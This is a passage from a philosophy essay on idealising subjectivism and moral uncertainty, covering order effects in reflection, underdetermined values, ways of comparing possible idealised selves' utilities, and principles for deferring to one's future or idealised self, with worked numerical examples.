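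Even if every idealised self learns the same things, they may learn them in different orders. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor mentions a model in which a person becomes more attached to her principles each time she brings them into balance with all she knows so far.

Suppose, for example, that a widow is deciding whether to leave her money to her nephew or to a malaria charity. The argument that distance makes no difference to what she owes a child in danger adds 3 to the weight she gives the charity. The argument that she owes her nephew gratitude for nursing her through two winters adds 4 to the weight she gives him. After considering each argument, she settles on the side with more weight, which adds a further 2 to that side because she starts to see herself as someone who holds that view.

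| Order of the arguments | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, then gratitude | Charity 5, nephew 0 | Charity 7, nephew 4 |
| Gratitude, then distance | Nephew 6, charity 0 | Nephew 8, charity 3 |

Both results are stable because she has heard every argument, hearing one again adds nothing, and in either case she can defend her choice with an argument she finds strong. In this model, the first argument she hears decides the outcome if the two weights differ by less than the bonus for settling. If gratitude had weighed 6, she would have favoured the nephew in either order. Even then, she would have favoured the charity if she had heard only the argument about distance.

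A well-informed self would know about order effects and could try to correct for them. If the widow subtracts the bonuses, the nephew wins by 4 to 3 whatever the order. But someone must first decide whether the bonus is a mistake. It might be a distortion, like the toothpaste in Sobel's ice-cream test, or it might be ordinary commitment, which people often admire. If it is commitment, subtracting it would change what she values. The correction would also fail to settle the question if both arguments weighed 3, because it would leave a tie.

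Chance meetings, like the order of arguments, can change which values a person ends up with. Carlsmith imagines a man who meets a woman with a taste for the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. He would have formed other values if he had met someone else. An idealised self who reflects alone avoids this, but solitude also affects the outcome. Gloor points out that an AI adviser has to choose some wording for its answers, and that different wordings may persuade people of different things.

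The answer may also depend on when a person stops reflecting. Gloor distinguishes *open-minded* reflection, in which a person keeps learning without committing herself, from *conservative* reflection, in which she guards her existing convictions. Open-minded reflection must become more conservative at some point, or it would never produce an answer. If there were an independent moral truth, the right time would be when she knew enough to recognise it. Gloor thinks there probably isn't one, and that without it no time is obviously right for everyone. A person who commits herself after a year may therefore reach different values than she would have after ten, without either time being a mistake.

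These differences might disappear given enough time, because the widow could hear so many arguments, in so many combinations, that the first one she happened to hear no longer mattered. Whether this happens depends on how people's minds work, and extra time alone does not ensure it. In the example, more time makes no difference once the arguments run out. Carlsmith tentatively guesses that people's conclusions depend a fair amount on where they start.

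### Choosing the procedure

These problems would be easier if one procedure were plainly the right one, but Carlsmith explains why such a procedure is hard to find. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to make paperclips and writes that goal in a fixed place in its program. She can then make the robot more knowledgeable and intelligent while checking that the goal stays the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such fixed place. Their values are tangled up with their beliefs, habits and ways of thinking. Under idealising subjectivism, a person's coherent values are whatever the procedure produces from this tangle, so the procedure cannot be required to leave those values unchanged.

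Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, since holding full information might require something like that. This enlarged self shows him its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirrored machines, computing something for which he has no concept. The enlarged self says that what they compute is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, but the enlarged self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he went through the same changes, but that does not settle whether the changes would give him insight or replace him with something alien.

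In a more ordinary case, an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to her. She now regards reading it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would regard it as enlightening. Whether her idealised self is an altruist may depend on whether the procedure includes the novel. A rule against influences that would have worked whatever their content, as a drug or a hypnotic pattern might, would not exclude the novel, because its content is what changes readers. The rule would also count against a person's love of her home town, since she would probably have come to love another town if she had grown up there.

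One could try to tell good procedures from bad ones by specifying the right procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, by appealing to her actual attitudes, or by appealing to her idealised attitudes. Carlsmith finds problems with all three.

The best candidate for a procedure that ignores a person's attitudes is full information. It is appealing because a fully informed person has no more facts to learn. But if facts alone cannot tell her what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them will not settle a conflict between two of her basic desires. It may also be strange to apply the idea to a creature so far from having full information. People deciding whether to put down an old dog do not ask what it would want if it had a vastly larger brain, and Carlsmith wonders what makes humans so different. One could add rules of reasoning that work well in science, such as a preference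 for simple theories. Scientists have reason to prefer simplicity if the truth is often simple, but subjectivists cannot defend simplicity in ethics this way because they do not think there is an independent truth about value.

Another proposal is to let the person's actual attitudes determine the procedure, so that she reflects in the way she now thinks best. But many people have no settled view about how to reflect, and their answers may depend on what they have just read or eaten. Telling them to use the best method doesn't help, because they haven't settled which method is best. The proposal also favours attitudes about reflection over all her others. If a woman wants her colleague to fail but wishes she didn't, she has two conflicting desires, and it takes an argument to show that the second should prevail because it is about the first.

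Her preferred method could also be a mistake. If it would lead her to give up something she cherishes, she may reasonably doubt it. On this proposal her doubt does not count, because her current view of the method determines what is correct. Some people would choose a method that locked in their present beliefs and kept them ignorant for ever. Objecting that they would not choose it if they were wiser appeals to their idealised attitudes rather than their current ones.

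That appeal is circular, because the right procedure would be the one the person would choose after going through the right procedure. Requiring a procedure to win the approval of the self it produces rules out few procedures. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well look back on the brainwashing as an awakening. Adding checks does not remove the problem either. Carlsmith supposes that ten copies of him think for a thousand years, and that another ten spend a thousand years checking every step. He can always ask for a hundred copies, or for someone to check the checkers, and he finds no natural place to stop.

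A more modest approach is to proceed in small steps, with each version of the person approving only the next. She might first get some sleep, then take a quiet month, then argue with a few well-chosen colleagues. This probably works well while the improvements are obvious. After that she has to decide which changes count as improvements, and a long series of small steps can lead to a self that she would have rejected at the start. The approach helps someone who needs a better judge than her present self, but it does not pick out one final judge.

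### Enoch and Sobel on the purpose of idealising

If there were an independent truth about value, we could choose between ways of idealising by how likely each was to find it, just as we prefer the more reliable of two watches. Enoch's challenge to subjectivism therefore bears on whether there is a single answer, because a subjectivist who has no reason of her own to idealise also has no reason to idealise in one way instead of another.

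Enoch considers two other reasons for appealing to idealised desires rather than actual ones. The first is that idealised desires give more plausible verdicts. He replies that many theories could be made to fit the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. The second is that people already reason this way, trying to imagine an option vividly before deciding whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that they believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value that vivid imagination helps them find.

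Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose idealisation to get the verdicts they wanted, since a theorist trying to rig the results would hardly choose a procedure whose results are notoriously hard to predict. His own defence rests on the accurate forecast that the ice-cream test illustrates, and he explains why such a forecast matters. A woman might long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. She wants to marry him in one sense, but in another she wants a marriage that she could not have with him. Sobel argues that informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, which gives a subjectivist a reason to prefer them without assuming that any marriage is good independently of what people want.

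Sobel also rejects the claim that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Enoch had argued that subjectivists want a person's good to engage her as she is, and that only her actual desires can ensure this. Sobel replies that a good she does not yet want need not be alien to her. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream may love it, and travellers happily ask local people to suggest restaurants they would enjoy. Counting every actual desire equally would also give weight to desires a person is alienated from, such as the spiteful woman's wish for her colleague to fail.

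Enoch's reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again starts from the observation that philosophers who ground normative facts in people's responses rarely count every actual response, and instead privilege some. He had already made this point against Donald Hubin, who counts only what people actually want for its own sake. Hubin does not idealise anyone, but Enoch thought he still had to explain why only some actual desires count. Sobel faces the same demand. Even if an informed desire fits its object better, he needs to explain why that should make it count for more in determining what is good for a person.

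On information, Sobel seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Anyone who thinks people benefit from getting what they want has a reason to distinguish the marriage a woman wants from the marriage she would get. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, likewise argues that subjectivism itself calls for idealising, though he thinks most subjectivists have idealised in the wrong way.

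But Sobel's defence does not supply a single procedure. He accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast, and his example of the first kisses suggests that no one could have such a forecast of every life. His defence also does not help the widow, who knows what the charity does and what her nephew did for her. Even with a more accurate picture of either, she may not know whether to subtract the bonus.

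### Testing for underdetermined values

A person's values are *underdetermined* if even all the facts about her do not fix a single reflective answer. Gloor, who calls such values "under-defined", proposes a test in which the person goes through the same reflection many times, or through versions that differ only slightly in how they make her wise and informed. Her values are underdetermined if she confidently adopts very different ones in different runs, or if she learns everything relevant and still cannot decide. By this test the widow's values are in principle underdetermined, since a change as small as swapping two arguments moves all her money.

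Something must vary between runs of the test, because a fully deterministic procedure gives the same result every time. It should be something the person would regard as irrelevant, such as the weather or which of two equally good books she read first, though people may disagree about what is irrelevant. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence for a single answer than disagreement is against one. If every run included the novel that makes people egoists, they might all end in egoism, and the altruist could still object that they had all gone wrong in the same way. Nobody can yet run the test on a real person, so for now we can only predict its result.

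Gloor treats underdetermination as a matter of degree. He compares doing good to being athletically fit. Fitness rules out spending every day on the sofa, but a marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and a person who wants to get fit may prefer one kind of training or have no preference. Similarly, someone's commitment to helping others impartially may settle that she should give to the poor instead of buying an expensive watch, without settling whether it is good to create additional happy people. If none of her decisions depend on the second question, she can leave it open. She might also knowingly accept that her reflection could lead to any of several conclusions. Gloor sees a problem only if she would have reflected differently had she realised this, for instance if she kept putting off making her own judgment because she believed there was a right answer to discover.

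Even if a person's possible idealised selves disagree about many things, the points on which they agree can still guide a choice. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and if none of the plausible ones would, then doing so would be a mistake for him. Similarly, the widow's two idealised selves disagree about her nephew and the charity, but neither would leave the money to a random stranger, so a friend can confidently advise her against that. How to represent such partial agreement is a further problem.

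## Representing uncertainty about the idealised self

Suppose for now that the question has a single answer and the person merely doesn't know it. The standard way to represent her position starts with a set of candidate utility functions, any of which might turn out to be her idealised self's. She has a credence in each candidate, and the credences add up to 1. The value of an option is the average of its utilities on the different candidates, weighted by those credences. With candidates u₁ to uₙ, the value of option *a* is

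V(a) = P(u₁) × u₁(a) + P(u₂) × u₂(a) + … + P(uₙ) × uₙ(a)

This is the same expected utility formula as in the cyclist example, except that here the utilities are uncertain. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the formula to people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Most of the difficulties it discusses also arise when the uncertainty is about possible selves.

Consider a donor choosing between an animal charity, A, and a human charity, B. She doesn't know how much weight her idealised self would give to animals.

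| Weight given to animals | Credence | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.3 | 10 | 4 |
| Some | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

The value of A is 3 + 2.5 + 0 = 5.5, and the value of B is 1.2 + 3 + 1.2 = 5.4. A scores slightly higher, even though the donor is 70% confident that her idealised self would prefer B, because the self who gives animals some weight prefers B only mildly, while the self who gives them strong weight prefers A by a wide margin. Whether she should follow this average is a question about deference.

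If she instead followed the single most probable candidate, she would give to B. Suppose she then notices that "some weight" covers two slightly different selves, one who counts fish and one who doesn't, and gives each a credence of 0.25. Both still prefer B by 6 to 5, but the most probable candidate is now the self who gives animals strong weight, so she would switch to A without having learned anything that bears on the choice. The weighted average doesn't change, because the two credences of 0.25 add up to the original 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues use cases like this to argue against following one's favourite theory.

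The average can also favour an option that the idealised self would certainly not choose. In one of their examples, Rebecca is equally confident that a good life is a pleasant one and that it is one of self-realisation. She can have a life of maximal pleasure, a life of perfect self-realisation, or a life that falls short of both by only one cocktail and one morning of contemplation. The third seems the sensible choice, but a self who knew which view was right would choose one of the first two. V therefore measures how good an option is given her uncertainty and does not predict what her idealised self would pick.

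### The problem of scale

The scale of each row in the donor's table is arbitrary, because doubling every utility in a function doesn't change the preferences it represents, including preferences between gambles. Doubling the last row, which represents the self who ignores animals, gives A 0 and B 12. That self wants what she wanted before, but B's overall value rises to 6.6 while A's stays at 5.5, so the choice reverses. Increasing the row's utilities by a little over 8% would be enough to reverse it.

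The problem is the size of the unit. The utilities of A and B differ by 6 in each row, which implies that the self who ignores animals prefers B to A as strongly as the self who gives them strong weight prefers A to B. Nothing in either self's own preferences shows that these differences are equal. Adding the same number to both utilities in a row would not affect the comparison between A and B, because it would raise both equally.

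One remedy is to find something that the candidates value equally and use it as a *common unit*. MacAskill and colleagues compare two utilitarians who want to maximise total welfare. One counts only humans, and the other counts all sentient creatures. It is natural to suppose that a human life has the same value for both, and that the one who counts animals sees more at stake. Similarly, the donor could let zero stand for giving nothing and suppose that every version of her would care equally about the people B helps. B is then worth 6 to the self who gives animals strong weight, so we multiply that row by 1.5, and A becomes worth 15. The averages become 7 for A and 6 for B.

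This assumes that the candidates differ only in how much they care about animals. But a self who prefers A so strongly to B might care more about animals than the donor does now, or less about people, and her choices between the charities would be the same either way. The same ambiguity affects the comparison of utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if its recipient is worse off. A prioritarian might care more than a utilitarian about the badly off, or less about everyone else.

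Points of agreement between theories do not always establish a common unit. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate this implies between their units can depend on the people's age. Suppose each person saved gains nine years. On one simple version of prioritarianism, one prioritarian unit matches nine utilitarian units if the people are sixteen, and nearly twice as many if they are sixty-four.

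A second remedy, *normalisation*, adjusts the candidates so that they share some statistical feature. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the distance between the best and the worst option as the same on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all acts into two classes. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Equalising the distances makes a lie as bad on the first theory as that agony is on the second, so she must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

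They prefer to equalise the *variance*, which measures how widely the values of the options spread around their mean. To do this, we subtract the mean from each value and divide the result by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. This is meant to give theories in which she has equal credence an "equal say". A theory on which all options were equally good would have no influence, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that.

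Giving each possible self an equal say is a reasonable aim if there is no fact about which self cares more, but it distorts the comparison if there is one. Reflection might leave the donor so detached that she hardly minded where the money went. If this self were wholly indifferent, she would have no influence on the average, but if she preferred B very slightly, normalisation would magnify that preference until it counted as much as any other self's. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the stakes really are higher according to some theories than others, so they recommend normalisation only for theories that cannot be compared.

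A third remedy uses only rankings. Under the Borda rule, which comes from voting theory, each candidate self gives an option a score equal to the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. We multiply each score by our credence in that self, then add up the results for each option. The rule assumes nothing about how strong the preferences are, so it can include a self whose preferences have no measurable strength, but it also ignores the strengths when we know them.

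MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the Borda rule with a judge who can convict a man she thinks innocent, call a retrial, or acquit him and cause a deadly riot. Conviction is best on the theory in which she has most credence (35%), but worst on the other two. The rule selects a retrial, which is best on one theory and second best on the others.

With only two options, as in the donor's case, all these ways of equalising the candidates amount to a vote weighted by credence, and B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But under the Borda rule, adding options she would never choose can change the winner. Suppose she adds three weaker animal charities to her list. The self who gives animals strong weight ranks them all between A and B, the self who gives them some weight ranks them below A, and the self who ignores animals thinks all four animal charities are equally worthless. A now wins by 2.0 to 1.6. Normalisation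 also requires deciding which options to include when measuring the spread.

### Versions of one person

Economists face a similar problem in comparing how strongly different people want things. The donor's case seems easier because all the candidates are versions of her. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people readily compare attitudes within one life. For example, we might say that Laura used to think stealing from big companies was only mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous. If that makes sense, it may also make sense to say that one possible version of the donor would care more about her gift than another would.

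But Laura has held both views and can remember the earlier one. The donor's two possible selves, one who ignores animals and one who gives them strong weight, are rival outcomes of the same reflection, so nobody will ever have been both. They share only a past, which is enough to compare them if reflection leaves most of the donor's character unchanged. For example, if both selves would mind toothache as much as she does now, we could use toothache as the unit and ask how many hours of it each would endure to redirect the money. But after centuries of reflection and a few additions to her brain, one of them might not mind toothache at all, and comparing the two would then be about as hard as comparing strangers.

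Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, avoids comparing theories. Makins recommends that a person who is unsure about morality ask how much she would desire an option, supposing a given theory is true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. The numbers then all measure the strength of one person's desires, so they are on a single scale.

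The philosopher Richard Bradley thinks comparisons across suppositions are confused. On his view, a supposition is a standpoint for evaluating options, and someone can compare two options only if she evaluates both from the same standpoint. Makins replies that Bradley's own example, of someone who finds a trip to the beach desirable if it is sunny but not if it rains, seems to involve a comparison across suppositions. People also compare probabilities this way. It makes sense to ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test. These comparisons can be hard to make, but that does not show they are meaningless.

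The donor could adapt the proposal by asking how much she wants the money to go to A, supposing that her idealised self would give animals strong weight. This solves the problem of scale but creates another. Makins allows that a person may be only partly moved by a theory she supposes to be true, which stops an improbable theory with enormous stakes from dictating her choices. Similarly, the donor might suppose that her idealised self would sacrifice everything for insects, and find that this moves her very little. Her reaction reflects her actual preferences, but an idealising subjectivist defines value by what the idealised self wants, so it doesn't answer the subjectivist's question.

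### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the donor's uncertainty concerns *facts about the world*. Her idealised self would know how much the animals suffer and what each charity achieves, but she doesn't. These facts can affect both what a gift to A does and how much her idealised self cares about it, so she should not average the effect and the weight separately. Suppose there is an even chance that the animals suffer intensely. If they do, A relieves 10 units of suffering and her idealised self gives each unit a weight of 0.8. If they don't, A relieves 2 units and her idealised self gives each a weight of 0.2. The expected value of A is half of 8 plus half of 0.4, or 4.2. Multiplying the average relief, 6, by the average weight, 0.5, would give only 3.

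She may also be unsure about her own psychology. Her lack of concern for fish could be a settled attitude or a habit that one visit to a fish farm would break. *Value uncertainty*, a blog post that sorts these kinds of doubt, compares inferring values from behaviour to fitting a curve, since many sets of values could explain the same behaviour. For example, Garry Kasparov might in principle have wanted to lose when he lost to the chess computer Deep Blue, though nobody who knew how strong the machine was would infer that.

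Even if she knew all this, there would be *reasoning she has not done*. She may accept that suffering matters whatever the species, and that she owes more to people than to chickens, without having worked out whether these views are consistent. MacAskill and colleagues compare moral uncertainty to uncertainty about the thousandth digit of π. The digit is fixed and anyone could calculate it, but someone who has not done so can reasonably have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is. Standard probability theory does not allow this credence, because it gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. MacAskill and colleagues leave this problem open, but any adequate theory will need to solve it, because people have to act before they have finished thinking.

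The donor may not know which of these sources her uncertainty comes from. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman who is sure it would be wrong to eat a chicken if chickens were persons. She is unsure whether they are, and she doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to order chicken. This supports combining the sources in one credence, even though reducing each would take different evidence.

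*Uncertainty about the procedure* is harder to combine with the rest. Suppose the donor is considering two ways of idealising herself. In one, she spends a year visiting farms and villages, and in the other she spends it in a library. If she gives each a credence of 0.5 of being the right procedure, her original credences might break down like this:

| | Farms and villages | Library | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
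| Strong weight for animals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Some weight | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| No weight | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value of A | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Value of B | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

A and B are nearly tied for her overall, but A is well ahead if the visits are the right procedure, and B is well ahead if the library is.

*Value uncertainty* classifies uncertainty by which of a person's values it concerns, rather than by its source: the values she has now, those she would have with better information, those she will have later, or her idealised values. The values she will have in ten years are a doubtful guide to her idealised ones, since misinformation, hormonal changes or the opinions of attractive people may have shaped them.

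### Unknown answers and missing ones

The credence of 0.5 in each procedure makes sense if one of them is right and the donor doesn't know which. If neither is right, perhaps because her values are underdetermined, there is no fact for the 0.5 to be a credence about, but it could still express a decision to give the two procedures equal influence. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* mentions a device of this kind, a "moral parliament" in which several moral views each receive some weight. Gloor notes that for someone who has surveyed the options and cannot decide, the parliament would be a makeshift way of coping with indecision and would not reflect any factual uncertainty.

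*Value uncertainty* similarly distinguishes uncertainty from conflict. Dana wants to maximise welfare and also wants to respect people's rights absolutely. She might waste years trying to discover which she "really" values, when she values both. She can still give each value a weight, but the weight would represent how important the value feels to her, not how likely she is to hold it.

A single probability is therefore a poor way to represent cases where there is no fact about which procedure is right. The weighted average ranks every pair of options, and if two are tied, any improvement to one breaks the tie. Suppose B becomes a little more effective, which adds 0.2 to its utility on every candidate. Its average rises to 5.6, and the donor should now prefer it to A. That is reasonable if she was estimating an unknown quantity and her estimates were close. It is much less plausible if there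 is no fact about which procedure is right. A is still far ahead after the visits, by 7.0 to 5.2, and B after the library, by 6.0 to 4.0, so a small gain in effectiveness does not seem enough to settle which option she should prefer.

We can avoid this by keeping the columns of the table apart. The donor then has a *set of credences*, with one distribution for each acceptable procedure. She ranks one option above another only if its value is higher on every distribution in the set. This produces a *partial ranking*, which leaves some pairs unordered, including A and B, with or without the improvement. A third charity that helps people in the same way as B but does half as much good would rank below both, since its value is 2.5 after the visits and 2.9 after the library. The partial ranking preserves whatever the acceptable procedures agree on, as in the case of the widow and the random stranger.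 It also retains the donor's ordinary uncertainty about the result of each procedure.

The drawback is that she gets no advice on choosing between A and B. No single utility function can represent a ranking with such gaps, so she can no longer maximise an average. She might also use a set of credences because her evidence is too poor to support an exact number, even if there is an answer. In that case she can hope to close the gaps by learning more. If there is no answer, no amount of information will close them, and she will have to choose a procedure, or a charity, on some other basis.

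### Value uncertainty without moral realism

If there are objective moral facts, the donor's credence of 0.3 that animals matter greatly expresses uncertainty about one of those facts. People who deny that there are such facts also worry about ethical questions and sometimes think they were wrong. Gloor argues that they can be uncertain about their idealised values, which people can be right or wrong about. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument can then be a discovery about what one would value on reflection, rather than just a drift from one set of goals to another.

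On this view the donor's table can stay as it is. The 0.3 becomes her credence that she would give animals strong weight after the right kind of reflection, and the problem of scale remains. But if her idealised self would give animals strong weight and a second donor's would ignore them, a realist has to say that at least one of the two selves is mistaken, while a subjectivist need not.

Gloor would replace the broad term "moral uncertainty" with narrower ones that distinguish uncertainty about one's idealised values, the possibility that those values are underdetermined, and uncertainty about whether objective moral facts exist. All three can apply to a person at once. If she thinks objective moral facts might exist, her idealised self's conclusions also matter to her as evidence of what those facts are.

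Among people who reject moral realism, this account suits subjectivists best, according to *Value uncertainty*, because many of them think a person's own values help determine which moral claims are true. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state facts but never do. They can be uncertain about what they would want on reflection, and may care about it if they think there are non-moral reasons, such as prudential ones, but they cannot regard this as uncertainty about morality. Noncognitivists think moral sentences express attitudes and do not describe anything. Philosophers disagree about whether noncognitivists can make sense of degrees of moral confidence. A noncognitivist donor could still fill in the table, because her attitudes to animals after a year of visits or a year in the library would be ordinary facts about her.

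## Deferring to the idealised self

The donor who averages over her possible idealised selves gets 5.5 for the animal charity and 5.4 for the human one. If she gives to the animal charity for that reason, she is practising *deference*, which means setting her own valuations to match what she expects another party to hold. She might refuse because she thinks deference evades responsibility for the choice. She also knows how she feels about chickens today, and it isn't obvious why the feelings of a hypothetical self should replace hers. Philosophers have studied deference most closely in cases where people defer to their own future beliefs.

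### Treating a later self as an expert

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle he called *Reflection*. If Cr₀ is a person's credence now and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time, then for any proposition A and any number r,

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

On the supposition that her later credence in A will be 80%, her present credence in A is 80%. If she doesn't know what her later credence will be, her present one is the average of the credences she might come to have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

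The cyclist with the soft tyre satisfies this principle. Before she touched the tyre, her credence in a puncture was 0.1. She thought there was a 0.225 chance of finding the tyre soft, which would raise her credence to 0.4, and a 0.775 chance of finding it firm, which would lower it to about 0.013. The weighted average of these two credences is 0.1, the same as her original credence. If she had expected the inspection to raise her confidence on average, she would have had reason to raise it the night before. Spohn (2023) points out that the idea does not depend on numerical probabilities. In 1968, Binkley proposed a version for plain belief, on which someone who now believes that she will believe something tomorrow should believe it already.

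Van Fraassen defended Reflection with an argument about betting. Someone who violates it will accept a *Dutch book*, which is a series of bets, some now and some later, that each seem fair to her at the time but together guarantee her a loss. One of the standard defences of conditionalisation has the same form, so if Reflection fails, that defence is doubtful too.

Reflection does seem to fail. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the counterexamples into six kinds. In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti. She knows she will later forget this dinner and remember only that she eats spaghetti one evening in ten, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection requires her to have that credence now, while she is eating it. In David Christensen's example, someone is about to take a drug that will make her 99% confident that she can fly by flapping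 her arms. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw what the sirens would do to his mind.

Briggs's own example is closer to idealised reflection. An agnostic is thinking of taking a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors hold that belief is a matter of choice. She is fairly sure she would graduate a theist. Whether she should count this as evidence that God exists depends on whether she thinks the university ruins its students' standards, makes them sensitive to evidence they used to miss, or does some of both.

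### Briggs's conditions

Briggs restricts the principle. Under *Qualified Reflection*, a person's present credences must match her expected later ones only if she is certain that she will conditionalise on what she learns and that what she learns will be true. Briggs also assumes that the person knows her present credences, will learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities, and accepts conditionalisation as the right way to update.

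The principle then follows from the axioms of probability. Suppose she finds out only that her later credence in A will be 0.8. She can work out which items on the list would bring her to 0.8. Since she will conditionalise, her current credence in A given each of these items is already 0.8. One of them is true, since she will learn only truths. The items are mutually exclusive, so her credence in A given that one of them is true is also 0.8. The woman eating spaghetti expects to forget, so she fails the first condition and can trust what she sees.

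Hardly anyone is certain that she will never forget or misjudge anything. Briggs therefore adds a version for imperfect trust, *Distorted Reflection*:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence she would reach by conditionalising on true evidence. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is about to tell her how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that she will be certain of whatever he says. She is 90% confident that he knows the result, and thinks that he will guess if he doesn't. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 plus half of 0.1, or 0.95. So her credence in heads now, supposing she will become certain of it, should be 0.95, because she expects her later certainty to be 0.05 too high.

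The formula is a theorem, and the person using it has to estimate the distortion herself. But it lets her partly trust her idealised self. If she suspects that years of philosophy seminars would leave her slightly too fond of clever arguments, she can discount her later conclusions slightly without ignoring them.

Briggs also explains why the betting argument for Reflection fails. A person who violates Reflection suspects that she will fail to conditionalise, which Briggs calls *self-doubt* rather than incoherence. She ought to doubt herself if somebody really is about to slip her the drug. Violating conditionalisation, however, is incoherent, so the betting argument for conditionalisation can stand.

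A fully informed idealised self meets Briggs's conditions better than any future self could, since by stipulation it forgets nothing, reasons without error and believes only truths. The donor therefore has good reason to defer to it on matters of fact. If she thinks it 90% likely that her fully informed self would believe that the chickens suffer, she should be 90% confident that they do, but this does not settle how much she should care about their suffering.

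### From belief to desire

Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, a blog post, states a parallel principle for desires. If D₁(A) is how desirable a person finds A now, and D₂(A) is how desirable she will find it later, then

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x

The desirability of A given B is the desirability of A and B together. Suppose a person knows that tomorrow she will learn something that makes her desperate to travel to Hamilton next weekend. She should already want to go, even though she can't yet say why.

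Schwarz derives this from Reflection for belief in a few steps:

1. Suppose she knows that she will later find A desirable to degree x, and that this will be her rational response to some new piece of evidence.
2. Take all the pieces of evidence she might get that make A desirable to degree x by her present lights. Let E be the claim that one of them is true. Since her desire will change only through learning, she knows that she will get one of these, and so will be certain of E.
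3. By Reflection for belief, she should be certain of E now.
4. Given each piece of evidence in E, A is desirable to degree x. Given E as a whole, its desirability is an average of these values, which is again x.
5. Since she should already be certain of E, she should already find A desirable to degree x.

The second step fails if her desires change in any other way. Schwarz's example is a knock on the head. If the knock will make her long for Hamilton, there may be no evidence conditional on which she now wants to go, and E may be empty. The altruist who could read the novel that turns readers into egoists is in the same position. She can foresee that she would want to keep her money, but nothing in the book gives her present self a reason to keep it.

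This limits the derivation's support for deferring to the idealised self. Learning changes how likely a person thinks the various possible worlds are, but not how much she values a fully described world. Lonnie can defer to Lonnie-Plus because both want Lonnie to feel better and they differ only about what milk would do to him. But the woman who wants her colleague to fail and her kinder idealised self could disagree about how much to value a fully described world, and Schwarz's principle gives her no reason to side with the kinder self.

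### Hoping one had chosen otherwise

Schwarz was responding to Arntzenius (2007), who adopts the maxim in *No Regrets* that if someone can tell in advance that she will regret a choice, it is not rational for her to make it. In Arntzenius's formulation, an option's present desirability should equal the probability-weighted average of its possible later desirabilities. He relies on this only where the person does nothing in the meantime except conditionalise on new evidence.

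To support the principle, Arntzenius imagines an agent whose friend began with the same credences and utilities as the agent and has since learned more. The friend isn't allowed to pass on the information but can advise the agent how to act. Arntzenius thinks the agent should surely follow this advice, and that a better-informed later self deserves the same trust. Railton's A+ also deserves this trust, as long as it differs from A only in what it knows.

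Arntzenius then uses the principle against *evidential decision theory*, which values an option by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability given that the person chooses that option. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in A if he predicted she would take only A, and nothing if he predicted she would take both. If dollars measure utility, taking A alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. Evidential decision theory therefore favours taking A alone.

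Suppose Mary types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads her choice. By then she does not completely trust her memory of what she typed. If box A is empty, having chosen both is worth 1 and having chosen A alone is worth 0. If it contains $10, the values are 11 and 10. So when she chose A alone, she knew that she would later prefer to have chosen both, whatever she saw.

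*Causal decision theory* avoids this result because it values options by what they would bring about. The predictor has already filled the boxes or left A empty, and in either case Mary gets $1 more by taking both. Seeing the contents only changes how likely she thinks each case is, and by Reflection for belief she cannot expect that likelihood to rise or fall on average.

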